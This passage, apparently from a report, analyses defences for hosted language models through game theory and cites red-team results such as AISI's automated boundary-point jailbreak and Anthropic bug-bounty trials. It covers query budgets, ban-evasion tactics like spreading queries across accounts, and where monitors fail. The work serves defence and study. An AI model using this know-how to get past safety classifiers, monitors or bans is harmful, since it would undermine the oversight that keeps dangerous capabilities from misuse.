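A voting defence that runs nine copies of every prompt uses roughly nine times the computing power, for harmless questions as well as harmful ones. Many of these defences also need another language model to paraphrase prompts or judge replies. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that this adds more computation and gives the company a second model to protect.

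Altering prompts can also make the answers worse. SmoothLLM changes characters throughout the prompt because any part could be an attack. Robey and colleagues report a modest but "non-negligible" loss of performance on ordinary prompts, which careful tuning can reduce. The damage is likely to be greatest where exact text matters, as in code.

The retry formula also applies to false alarms. If a classifier draws a new verdict each time a message is sent and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, a user who sends 50 harmless messages has about a 40% chance of at least one wrongful block. The user can usually get past the block by sending the message again, as an attacker would. A deterministic classifier would keep blocking the same message until the user reworded it.

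When a random draw is kept for a whole account, wrongful blocks fall unevenly on users. Suppose safeguard A wrongly blocks 1% of chemistry questions, safeguard B wrongly blocks 3%, and each is equally likely to be drawn. If the company redraws for every query, every chemist has 2% of their questions blocked on average. If it draws once per account, half of them have 3% blocked for as long as the draw lasts, and they may not know that other people are blocked less often. Developers who build on the service also find faults harder to trace, because a request that fails on a customer's account may work on the developer's.

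## Query budgets, account bans and updates

An attacker using a hosted service can't read its defences, but he can keep querying it. Each query is an attempt that also shows him whether that prompt gets past the safeguards. The more queries he can make, the closer he comes to the position of the attacker in the sequential game, who sees the defender's whole strategy before acting.

### Queries needed and queries available

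The attacker only has to find one attack that works. Suppose he has 100 candidates, exactly one of them gets past a fixed defence, and he has no reason to prefer any of them. With n queries, he finds the one that works with probability n/100. With one query, he succeeds 1% of the time, as in the simultaneous game, because he has to choose before seeing anything. With 100 queries, he is certain to succeed, as he would be if he could see the defence, even though he still doesn't know how the service would answer prompts he hasn't sent.

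To choose between the two models, compare the number of queries the attacker needs with the number he can make. The number he needs depends on how rare working attacks are, how much each reply tells him and how skilled he is. The number he can make is his query budget, which ends when he runs out of money, the company bans him or the defence changes. Here are the limits for an imaginary attacker:

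| What stops him | Assumption | Queries he can make |
|---|---|---|
| Money | He has $500, and a query costs one cent | 50,000 |
| Bans | He has ten accounts, each lasting 40 queries on average | 400 |
| An update | The company replaces its classifier in 14 days, and he sends 1,000 queries a day | 14,000 |

His budget is about 400 queries. Doubling his money would not help him, but ten more accounts would double the budget.

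Suppose an attacker can make 400 queries. If one candidate attack in ten works, he needs about ten queries and will almost certainly find a working attack, so the sequential game describes him well. If one in 10,000 works, the probability that at least one of his 400 queries succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 4%. His best hope is to choose those queries well, using published jailbreaks or practice on an open model. The simultaneous game is closer in this case, because he acts mainly on what he expects the defence to be.

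Even with a large query budget, a jailbreaker differs from the attacker in the standard sequential game, who observes the defences without consequence and picks the best attack available. Each failed attempt may alert the company, and the jailbreaker will probably stop at the first attack that is good enough.

### An automated attack with one bit per query

Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, measured how many queries one attack needed against two commercial services. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. One target was Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trains these classifiers on examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. The other target was the classifier that screened prompts to OpenAI's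 GPT-5. The researchers attacked the versions running in November 2025.

Their program searched automatically for an attack. It saw only whether the service flagged each query, which is one bit of information. They then tested the finished attack on biological misuse questions that they had not used to develop it, and checked the answers for specific technical details:

| | Anthropic's classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
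|---|---|---|
| Queries to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of those queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with it | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 queries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

With basic follow-up prompting, the scores against Anthropic's classifiers rose to 68% on average and 80.4% for the best attempts. The averages exclude queries that returned nothing, so a typical query achieved less than these averages. The two services also faced different questions, so the scores don't show which had the better defence.

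The 660,000 one-bit replies carry at most about 83 kilobytes of information. The classifier is a language model, and the weights of such models usually fill gigabytes. The program therefore found a working attack after learning very little of the classifier's strategy.

A query against Anthropic's service cost about a twentieth of a cent, so the price would deter few attackers. But the $330 covers only the queries, and Davies and colleagues also spent months developing the method. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help.

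The researchers used accounts exempt from bans, and they say repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. They also assumed a deterministic classifier and did not test highly random ones. The program attacked only the classifiers. To get past the model's own refusals, the researchers used a jailbreak that a person had found, although AISI says such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers.

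The sequential game fits an attacker who meets these conditions much better than it fits an ordinary customer. A customer whose account lasts 40 queries would need 16,500 accounts to send 660,000. Even a simple test classifier, which Davies and colleagues made by prompting the small model GPT-4.1-nano, took 25,000 to 30,000 queries to beat. Either game can therefore fit the same classifier, depending on whether the company bans people who keep triggering it.

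### What people find by hand

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model guarded by an earlier version of its classifiers (Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). Participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people had done so by the end of the week. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across many harmful requests. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

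These participants found one universal jailbreak in roughly 300,000 chats, while AISI's program used 660,000 queries. This comparison is very rough because the trials involved different models, classifiers and topics. But the costs differ greatly. At $20 an hour, the participants' 3,700 hours of work would cost $74,000. Someone who searches by hand is likely to run out of time or patience first, while bans and updates are the main obstacles for someone with a working program.

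Anthropic points out two ways in which the trial was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants had a fixed defence to study. The trial was harder in another way, because many attackers would be satisfied with one answer. Of the 13,960 people who tried the demo, 339 got past the first question.

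In an earlier two-month private trial, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how often paid testers found high-risk vulnerabilities in four later systems at Anthropic. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

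| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| One classifier that reads the prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |
| The production version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, and none found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in that much detail. The counts in the table are small, so the apparent steady improvement is uncertain. If testers find vulnerabilities at random and at a constant rate, one discovery in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate from one in 36,000 to one in 7.8 million. This overlaps with the range for the oldest system, one in 31,000 to one in 100,000. Cunningham and colleagues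 also note that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The number of queries an attacker needs also depends on what he wants to know. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful topics. Companies have focused their defences on a few dangerous subjects. By the end of 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, although the expert time needed for biological misuse had risen 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

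Cybersecurity safeguards have varied just as widely in 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. Anthropic reported in June that government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

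Some of this difference may come from the tests. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed AISI its monitoring model's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. An ordinary attacker sees none of this and would probably need longer. Fable 5's classifiers also blocked many harmless requests, which makes attacks harder but the service less useful.

### The effect of bans

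The retry formula in the previous section assumes that nobody stops the attacker. Now suppose that each try succeeds with probability s, and that after each failure the company bans him with probability b. Let P be his chance of succeeding before he is banned. He succeeds on the first try with probability s. With probability (1 − s)(1 − b), he fails but keeps his account, which puts him back where he started. Therefore

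P = s + (1 − s)(1 − b)P,

and solving for P gives

P = s / (s + (1 − s)b).

With s = 0.01 and b = 0.05, this is 0.01 / 0.0595 ≈ 17%. Without bans, he would succeed eventually. If he has ten accounts that the company can't link to each other, all ten fail with probability 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 16%, so he succeeds with probability 84%. With 25, he succeeds about 99% of the time.

| Success per try | Ban risk per failure | One account | Ten accounts |
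|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 84% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 62% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 18% |

When both probabilities are small, P is close to s/(s + b), so it depends mostly on their ratio. A company can therefore make attacks less likely to succeed or bans more likely, with much the same effect. Bans alone offer little protection if attacks often work. At s = 0.5, an attacker facing a 5% ban risk succeeds 95% of the time with a single account.

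The calculation for ten accounts assumes that they are independent. First, the company must not notice that they belong to the same person. If it links them and closes all ten together, the attacker's chance falls back towards the 17% for one account. Second, failing on one account must not make the attack less likely to work on the next. If half of all harmful requests succeed on 2% of tries and the rest never do, the average is still 1%, but an attacker with ten accounts succeeds only 48% of the time, because extra accounts don't help with a request that never works.

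Bans are a bigger obstacle for an attacker who wants many answers, unless he has a reliable attack. If he needs three separate successes on one account at s = 0.01 and b = 0.05, his chance is P³, or about 0.5%. Once he has found a universal jailbreak, nearly every query succeeds, so he has few failures that could get him banned.

An attacker may also learn the ban rule. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a company that bans everyone at their twentieth failure lets about 18% of attackers succeed first (1 − 0.99²⁰), roughly as many as one that bans after 5% of failures at random. But an attacker who knows the fixed limit can stop at 19 failures and, if old failures expire, resume on the same account later. A random rule has no safe number of failures, although it will occasionally ban an honest user after a single mistaken flag.

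Companies can respond more gradually than the formula allows. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says that an account that reaches certain risk thresholds may face closer automated review and sometimes review by staff. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to the most sensitive abilities, or suspend or ban it. Stricter blocking lowers s for all the attacker's later queries, so he can lose most of his chance of success while his account remains open. OpenAI also says that the thresholds differ between products and will keep changing, which makes them harder to learn.

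### Monitoring across queries

A classifier that judges one query at a time can't distinguish a curious student from someone making his ten-thousandth jailbreak attempt, but counting the flags on each account often can. Cunningham and colleagues ran their production classifier on a month of real traffic without acting on its verdicts, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. At that rate, a typical user who sends 1,000 queries averages half a flag and will almost never get ten. An attacker whose attempts nearly all trigger the classifier gets ten flags in about ten queries.

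Some honest users are flagged much more often than average. If the classifier flags 1% of a toxicologist's queries, she has a 54% chance of at least ten flags in 1,000 queries. A company that bans users at ten flags would soon ban many toxicologists. This is one reason for staff review and for the special access that OpenAI offers vetted researchers.

Davies and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring against their own attack, which triggered many flags. Even at one dollar each, the 16,500 accounts in the earlier example would cost 50 times as much as the queries.

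An attacker can respond by spreading his queries across many accounts so that none of them looks unusual. To catch him, the company has to look for similar queries across accounts as well as count flags within each one. OpenAI says it runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, though the system card doesn't report how often they catch an attacker who spreads his queries this way.

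Banning attackers is harder when they reach the model through another company's product. Thousands of people may share one developer account, and banning it would cut them all off. OpenAI lets developers attach a safety identifier to each request so that it can act against individual end users. How well this works depends partly on whether developers use the identifiers and how easily someone can get a new one.

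Monitoring works best while the attacker is still searching for a jailbreak, because that is when he fails most often. Once he finds one, his harmful requests get past the classifier without a flag, so his traffic may start to look more innocent. Checking more of his requests doesn't necessarily solve this, because a jailbreak that gets past the monitor once will often get past it again. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. If its misses were independent, an attacker would get five requests in a row past it only about 0.03% of the time, but since they often aren't, the true chance could be much higher.

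### Patches and the speed of a search

A banned attacker keeps what he has learned, so he can open another account and continue where he stopped if the defence has not changed. An update to the defence can make that knowledge useless. The two measures work well together because bans slow his search, which gives the company more time to update the defence.

At ten queries a second, 660,000 queries take about 18 hours. At one a second, they take nearly eight days, and under a limit of 1,000 a day they take 660 days. A weekly classifier update would come too late to stop the fastest search but would interrupt the other two. Limits on query speed can matter as much as limits on the total number of queries, although an attacker with several accounts can search faster by using them all at once.

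Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. The US government learned of this and restricted access to the model on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Access returned on 1 July. According to Anthropic, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do.

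This patch targeted one technique, and an attacker can look for another. OpenAI reports a similar repair to GPT-5.6. Its own automated search, which used over 700,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, found a universal jailbreak. With that jailbreak, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks when the safeguards' blocking was off, 10.0% when it was on, and 0% after further changes. OpenAI also worked to fix the jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. The Decoder reports that AISI could not verify how well OpenAI's final updates to GPT-5.5 worked.

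Patching jailbreaks one at a time, even quickly, does little unless the next one takes a long time to find. Suppose the company notices each jailbreak as soon as the attacker starts using it and patches it 24 hours later, and he then starts searching for another. If a search takes six hours, he has a working jailbreak for 24 of every 30 hours, or 80% of the time. If it takes 100 hours, he has one for 24 of every 124 hours, or 19% of the time.

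The company also has to know that a jailbreak exists. A tester reports it, while a criminal keeps quiet and may use it rarely to avoid attention. After the Amazon report, Anthropic announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock and a programme through which outside researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks also describes the programme. These measures shorten the wait between a report and a fix, but they can't help Anthropic learn sooner of a jailbreak that is kept secret.

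Some updates make a defence less strict. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company then spent several weeks rewriting its rules to let more harmless requests through. After a change like this, a prompt that used to fail may work, so an attacker who kept a record of failed prompts would have to test some of them again. The company also has to check that reducing false alarms hasn't created a new vulnerability.

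### When attackers share what they find

So far each attacker has searched alone. If one of them publishes a working jailbreak, everyone else needs only one query to use it. The earlier attacker, who can send 400 queries when one candidate in 10,000 works, succeeds 4% of the time on his own. A thousand such attackers can send 400,000 queries between them and will almost certainly find several working jailbreaks, even if each chooses his candidates at random. If they share the results, banning any one of them has little effect.

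Anthropic's public trial probably understated this effect. It offered $20,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions with a universal jailbreak, which gave participants a reason not to share promising ideas. People who wanted the answers more than the prize might have worked together and finished sooner.

Publishing a jailbreak gives it to the company as well as to other attackers, so they can use it only until the next patch. An attacker who keeps it private may be able to use it for longer, but other attackers still have to search for their own. A small group that shares it privately gets some of both benefits, but a member might report it or post it.

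Anthropic has proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is that takes sharing into account. Two of its four criteria cover how far the jailbreak extends what an attacker could already do and how many tasks it works for. The other two cover how much skill and how many retries it takes to use, and how easily someone can obtain it. A jailbreak that is widely available online and works on the first try scores high on these last two, because an attacker needs almost no query budget to use it.

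A company therefore can't work out how many queries an attacker needs by looking only at its own defence. A new classifier may take 660,000 queries to beat on the day it launches. A month later it may take only one, if somebody has posted an attack that still works. The simultaneous game may fit most attackers until the attack is posted, and the sequential game fits them afterwards, until the company blocks the attack.

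## Choosing a game for a defence that is partly observed

Many people who attack hosted services fit neither game exactly. They have read the system card, tried some prompts and perhaps seen an attack that somebody posted, so they know something about the defence but far from everything. Game theorists have developed three kinds of model for such attackers, mostly with airports, flights and ports in mind:

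| Model | What the attacker sees | Deployment it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain observation | The whole strategy with probability p, otherwise nothing | A private classifier that may have leaked |
| Partial commitment | How often the defender uses each visible option, but not what it hides behind them | A public model behind a hidden classifier |
| Limited samples | A certain number of past draws from the defender's mix | A service that keeps redrawing its safeguards while an attacker probes it |

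### Not knowing whether the attacker can see

Korzhyk and colleagues begin with a small game in which observation changes the best defence. They give only the payoffs, but here is one way to read them. A company can investigate suspicious accounts at a cost of 1. An investigation gets an attacker banned, but too late to undo the harm. In each cell, the first number is the company's payoff and the second is the attacker's:

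| | Attacks | Stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't investigate | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Investigates | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

In the simultaneous game, the company never investigates, because investigating lowers its payoff by 1 whatever the attacker does. The attacker expects this and attacks, so the company gets a payoff of 1.

If the attacker can see the company's strategy, the company does better by investigating half the time. Attacking and staying away are then each worth 1/2 to the attacker. Game theorists usually assume that an indifferent attacker does what the defender prefers, since the defender could make him strictly prefer it by investigating very slightly more often. The attacker therefore stays away, and the company averages (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5.

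Now suppose that the attacker sees the strategy with probability p and otherwise sees nothing, and that the company can't tell which. If he sees it, investigating half the time earns the company 2.5 instead of 1, a gain of 1.5. If he doesn't, the investigations cost an average of 0.5 and have no effect on him. Investigating half the time is therefore better when

1.5p > 0.5(1 − p), which means p > 1/4.

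The company doesn't have to consider any other mix. Investigating less than half the time costs money without keeping an observant attacker away, and investigating more than half the time costs more than necessary. The threshold doesn't depend on what an attacker who sees nothing does, because investigating lowers the company's payoff by 1 in either column. The company therefore only needs to judge whether p is above or below 1/4. More generally, if a strategy gains the defender G when the attacker sees it and loses L when he doesn't, the defender should prefer it when p exceeds L/(G + L).

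Korzhyk and colleagues show that this model becomes the sequential game at p = 1 and the simultaneous game at p = 0. For values of p in between, the best defence may not be optimal in either game. Finding it is harder than in this example because a defender can choose from infinitely many mixes. *Solving Stackelberg games with uncertain observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) offers a method that alternates between solving a simultaneous game and a sequential one.

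The model suits a company that worries about a leak of its classifier's weights. An attacker who has the stolen weights can study everything the classifier does, while other attackers know nothing about it, so the company can treat p as the share of attackers who have the weights. The model is less suitable for ordinary users of a chat service, nearly all of whom learn a little about the defence.

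### When both games recommend the same defence

In some games the defender can ignore p. In Korzhyk and colleagues' security games, the attacker picks one target, and each side's payoff depends only on which target that is and whether it is guarded. Guarding that target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, though not necessarily by the same amount.

They prove that if any guard who can protect a group of targets can also protect just part of that group, every strategy that is best for the defender in the sequential game is also an equilibrium strategy in the simultaneous game, and remains one for every value of p.

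The proof has two steps. First, the defender's equilibrium strategies in the simultaneous game are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best available payoff, even though the game isn't zero-sum. Second, the defender's best strategy in the sequential game must also minimise this payoff. If a strategy left the attacker with more than the minimum, the defender could add a little protection to all the attacker's most tempting targets while keeping them more tempting than the rest. The attacker would still choose one of them but would be more likely to meet a guard, so the original strategy can't have been the best.

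This also removes a difficulty with the simultaneous game, in which the attacker sees nothing and has to predict the defence from the defender's payoffs. A jailbreaker is unlikely to know how a company weighs a biological attack against a lost customer. In these security games, the company can work out its equilibrium strategy from the attacker's payoffs alone. It also doesn't need to guess which equilibrium the attacker has in mind, because every equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with every equilibrium strategy for the other.

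A company resembles this defender if it divides a fixed amount of protection among harmful topics. For example, it may accept wrongly blocking 0.1% of harmless requests and decide how strict to be about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity within that limit. But if the company is also deciding how many harmless requests to block in total, the theorem doesn't apply, because extra protection then has a drawback even when nobody attacks, as the investigations did.

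The theorem can also fail when a guard must cover several targets together. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, a single guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker cares only about the first pair, and the defender would much rather he attacked target 1 than target 2. Guarding that pair reduces target 1's appeal faster than target 2's, so too much protection drives him to target 2. In the sequential game, the defender guards each pair half the time, the attacker chooses target 1, and the defender's payoff is 9.5. In the simultaneous game, the defender has no reason to guard targets that nobody attacks, so it always guards the first pair. The attacker then chooses target 2, and the defender's payoff is −2.

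The two models can also disagree when the attacker can hit several targets. Suppose he hits two out of three, and the defender has one guard. The defender loses 11 from an attack on target 1 if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. An attack on either of the others loses him 3 if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. If the attacker can see the defender's strategy, the defender guards target 1 two-thirds of the time, which is just enough to make the attacker choose the other two, and loses 5 on average. In the simultaneous game, the guard can't influence where the attacker goes, so the defender leaves target 1 unguarded, because a guard reduces the loss by only 1 there but by an average of 1.5 at either of the others. The attacker always hits target 1, and the defender loses 12.5 on average.

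Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings to find out how often the models disagree. When the attacker could hit only one target, the best strategy for the sequential game was also an equilibrium strategy in the simultaneous game in more than 94% of games, even with bundled protection. Disagreements were much more common when the attacker could hit two or three targets. A jailbreaker who wants one answer is like the attacker with one target, but someone with a universal jailbreak can use it on many topics. A company that worries mainly about universal jailbreaks therefore can't assume that the best defence is the same in both games.

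### Public weights behind a hidden classifier

Conitzer's partial commitment suits a service with both public and hidden components. It groups defences that look the same from outside. Over time, attackers learn how often the defender uses each group. They can't learn which defence it uses within a group, so they expect it to use whichever one is best for the defender.

Conitzer illustrates this with four defences and two attacks. To make the example concrete, suppose that a company can run either of two public models with either of two hidden classifiers, X and Y. Attack A gets past Y, and attack B gets past X. The company's payoff again comes first:

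| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 with X | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Model 1 with Y | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Model 2 with X | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Model 2 with Y | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the attacker sees nothing, the company runs model 1 with X, which gives it the highest payoff against either attack. The attacker expects this and uses attack B, so the company gets 2. If the attacker knows how often the company uses each of the four defences, the company runs model 1 and divides its time evenly between X and Y. Both attacks are then equally good for the attacker, who by the usual convention uses attack A, so the company gets 6.5.

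When the classifiers are hidden, that plan fails. With model 1, X gives the company a better result than Y against both attacks, and outsiders couldn't tell if the company always used X. Attackers therefore won't believe that it ever uses Y with model 1. But with model 2, X does better against attack A and Y does better against attack B, so the company has a reason to use Y if attackers use both attacks. Its best plan is to run model 1 with X half the time and model 2 with Y half the time. The attacker uses each attack half the time, and the company gets (7 + 2 + 4 + 1)/4 = 3.5 on average.

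The attacker in this model knows how often the company runs each public model but not which one will answer his next prompt. Someone attacking a real service may know both. If he can recognise the model before he attacks, the company's payoff is 2 when it runs model 1. When it runs model 2, each side does best to choose each of its two options half the time, which gives the company (5 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2.5. The company therefore does best to always run model 2, and its payoff is 1 less than if the attacker could not recognise the model.

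A company that openly runs a single public model is in this last position. The attacker already knows the public part of the defence, so only the company's choice of hidden classifier and his choice of attack form a simultaneous game, at least until his queries start to reveal what the classifier blocks.

Hiding a single component can change the result enormously. Here is the smallest version of a game that Conitzer uses to prove this, with labels added:

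| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard 1 | 0.01, 0 | 0.01, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.5 |
| Safeguard 2 | 0.02, 0.75 | 0.02, 0 | 1, 0.5 |

If attackers can see how often the company uses each safeguard, the company uses them equally often. Each attack is then worth 0.375 to an attacker, less than the 0.5 for staying away, so attackers stay away and the company gets 0.995. If attackers can't tell the safeguards apart, they expect the company to use safeguard 2 every time, because it always costs 0.01 less. They therefore use attack 1, and the company gets 0.02.

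Conitzer extends this to any number of safeguards, with the company getting nearly the full benefit if attackers can tell them all apart but almost none if even two look alike. He also constructs games in which attackers need to distinguish only two groups of safeguards for the company to get nearly the full benefit. Counting the visible components of a real service therefore doesn't show how much a hidden one matters.

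In randomly generated games, most of the benefit of observation appeared when the number of distinguishable groups rose from one to two. Conitzer solved these games by assuming a trusted mediator who sends each side private advice. A company and its attackers have no such mediator, so the company may not get most of the benefit by making just one component visible. Without a mediator, solving the game is NP-hard even when no group contains more than two defences, so no known method can solve every large case quickly.

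### Seeing a limited number of draws

The third kind of model lets the attacker watch the defender before attacking. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the attacker makes a fixed number of observations, each showing one complete draw from the defender's mix. He starts with a belief about how likely each mix is, updates it after each observation, and then attacks the target that looks best. The defender knows how many observations the attacker will make.

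The defender can do better against an attacker who sees more. In one example, a defender has one guard for two targets, worth 1 and 0.99 to the attacker. The game is zero-sum, and an attack on the guarded target gives both sides 0. The guard is at target 1 with probability x, and the attacker initially treats all values of x as equally likely.

With one observation, the attacker goes wherever he didn't see the guard. He sees the guard at target 1 with probability x and then attacks target 2, which is unguarded with probability x. Otherwise he attacks target 1, which is unguarded with probability 1 − x. The defender's expected payoff is

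−0.99x² − (1 − x)²,

and the best it can achieve is −0.497, with x close to 1/2.

With two observations, the attacker may see the guard once at each target. He then believes both are equally protected and attacks target 1, because it is worth slightly more. The defender can exploit this by guarding target 1 about 61% of the time, which raises the defender's payoff to −0.469.

The defender gains only if it knows how many observations the attacker has made. If it guards target 1 with probability 0.61 and the attacker knows the whole strategy, he attacks target 2 and the defender gets about −0.60, whereas guarding the targets almost equally would have guaranteed −0.497. An and colleagues warn that a strategy tuned to an exact number of observations could backfire seriously if the estimate is slightly wrong. A company is likely to get the number wrong if it has to guess how many queries an attacker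 has sent from accounts it can't link.

Their later model, in *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (An, Brown and colleagues, 2013), lets the attacker decide after each observation whether to attack or observe again. Each observation lowers his payoff by λ, which can represent delay or the risk of getting caught.

The attacker always stops observing eventually, because each new observation changes his belief less than the last but costs the same. Let M be the largest difference that a guard makes to his payoff at any target, and let N be the number of pure strategies the defender has. If he starts by treating all mixes as equally likely and has made t observations, one more can raise his expected payoff by at most M/(N + t + 1). Once this bound falls below λ, the cost of an observation, he attacks. Suppose success is worth $1,000 more to him than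 failure, each observation costs $10, and the defender has two possible configurations. He then makes at most 98 observations, and often far fewer. Doubling the cost of an observation roughly halves this limit, so bans, which raise that cost, can limit what an attacker learns even if he has plenty of money.

### The cost of assuming a fully informed attacker

A defender who doesn't know how much an attacker has seen could assume that the attacker knows the defender's whole strategy. *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) calculates how much the defender can lose by assuming this in a zero-sum security game. It compares how two defenders do against an attacker with k observations, one who prepared for a fully informed attacker and one who correctly prepared for k observations.

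Suppose there are m guards, each able to cover at most d targets at once, and all payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The first defender's expected payoff falls short of the second's by at most

2√(ln(mdk + 1)/k) + 2/(mdk + 1).

For md = 10, the limits are:

| Observations, k | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 |

The largest shortfall that these payoffs allow is 2. A limit of 0.53 is therefore a weak guarantee, while 0.07 would satisfy most defenders.

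The total number of targets doesn't appear in the formula. After k observations, the attacker has seen guards at no more than mdk different targets, so at least one of the mdk + 1 most valuable targets has never had a guard while he was watching. He always attacks one of those mdk + 1, and the defender can ignore the rest. Blum and colleagues then bound the probability that he badly misestimates the protection at those targets from his samples.

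In a zero-sum game, a defence prepared for a fully informed attacker guarantees the defender a minimum payoff whatever the attacker knows, and the attacker's mistakes can only raise that payoff. The shortfall is the extra gain the defender forgoes by not exploiting the attacker's ignorance, but the defender doesn't have to estimate k. If the defender can find only a strategy whose guarantee is within α of the best, the limit on its shortfall rises by α. This is useful because no company can calculate its ideal defence exactly.

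For every k, Blum and colleagues also construct a game in which the shortfall is about 0.16/√(k + 1), or 0.016 at 100 observations. This is far below the upper limit of 0.53, so that limit may be quite pessimistic for many games. But in general, the shortfall can't shrink faster than 1/√k.

Their other lower bound is much larger and applies when m and d are large enough compared with the number of observations, k. For example, suppose there are 100 targets and one guard, and the defender gets 1 if the attacker meets the guard and 0 otherwise. Against a fully informed attacker, the defender can do no better than guard each target 1% of the time, which gives an average of 0.01. Now suppose the attacker watches once and believes that the guard is always wherever he saw it. Two of the targets are very slightly more valuable than the others, and the defender assigns the guard to one of these at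 random each time. The attacker sees the guard at one, attacks the other and meets the guard half the time, so the defender gets an average of 0.5.

To do the same with more observations, the defender needs much more coverage. The general construction requires 2md to be at least the number of ways of choosing k things from 2k, so md must be at least 126 for k = 5 and at least 92,378 for k = 10. It also works only if the attacker takes his samples at face value, without considering whether the defender is exploiting him.

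An and colleagues reported that defenders gained significantly by taking limited surveillance into account. This seems to conflict with Blum and colleagues' advice because An and colleagues didn't restrict their test games to zero-sum ones, and the guarantee fails in games that aren't zero-sum.

### When payoffs are not exact opposites

Blum and colleagues give a simple game in which assuming a fully informed attacker is a serious mistake. It has one guard and two targets that matter. The attacker gets 1 for attacking an unguarded target and 0 for attacking a guarded one. The defender's payoffs are different at the two targets:

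| | Guarded | Unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on target 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attack on target 2 | 0 | −1 |

The defender's best strategy against a fully informed attacker is to guard each target half the time. The attacker is then indifferent between the targets and by convention chooses target 1, which gives the defender 1/2. But an attacker who has watched an odd number of draws will have seen one target guarded more often than the other. Half the time this leads him to attack target 2, so the defender's average payoff is 0. A larger odd number of observations doesn't raise that average, because the two targets still never look equally guarded.

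The defender can solve this problem by guarding target 1 slightly less than half the time. (Blum and colleagues' text has the defender guard it slightly more, but this seems to be a slip, because the attacker would then prefer target 2.) The defender's expected payoffs are approximately:

| How often target 1 has the guard | 101 observations | 1,001 observations | Attacker knows the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
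| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 45% | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 40% | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With 101 observations, the attacker's estimate of the guard rate is typically off by about five percentage points, so the defender needs a larger margin than with 1,001.

Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, show that this problem is common. In non-zero-sum games, the best mixed commitment usually leaves the attacker indifferent between a response that the defender wants and one that it doesn't, so any error in what he observes can lead him to choose the unwanted one. They prove that when the defender has two options, its payoff from this commitment can stay below the ideal however many observations the attacker makes. The same commitment also did badly on average in random security games with five targets.

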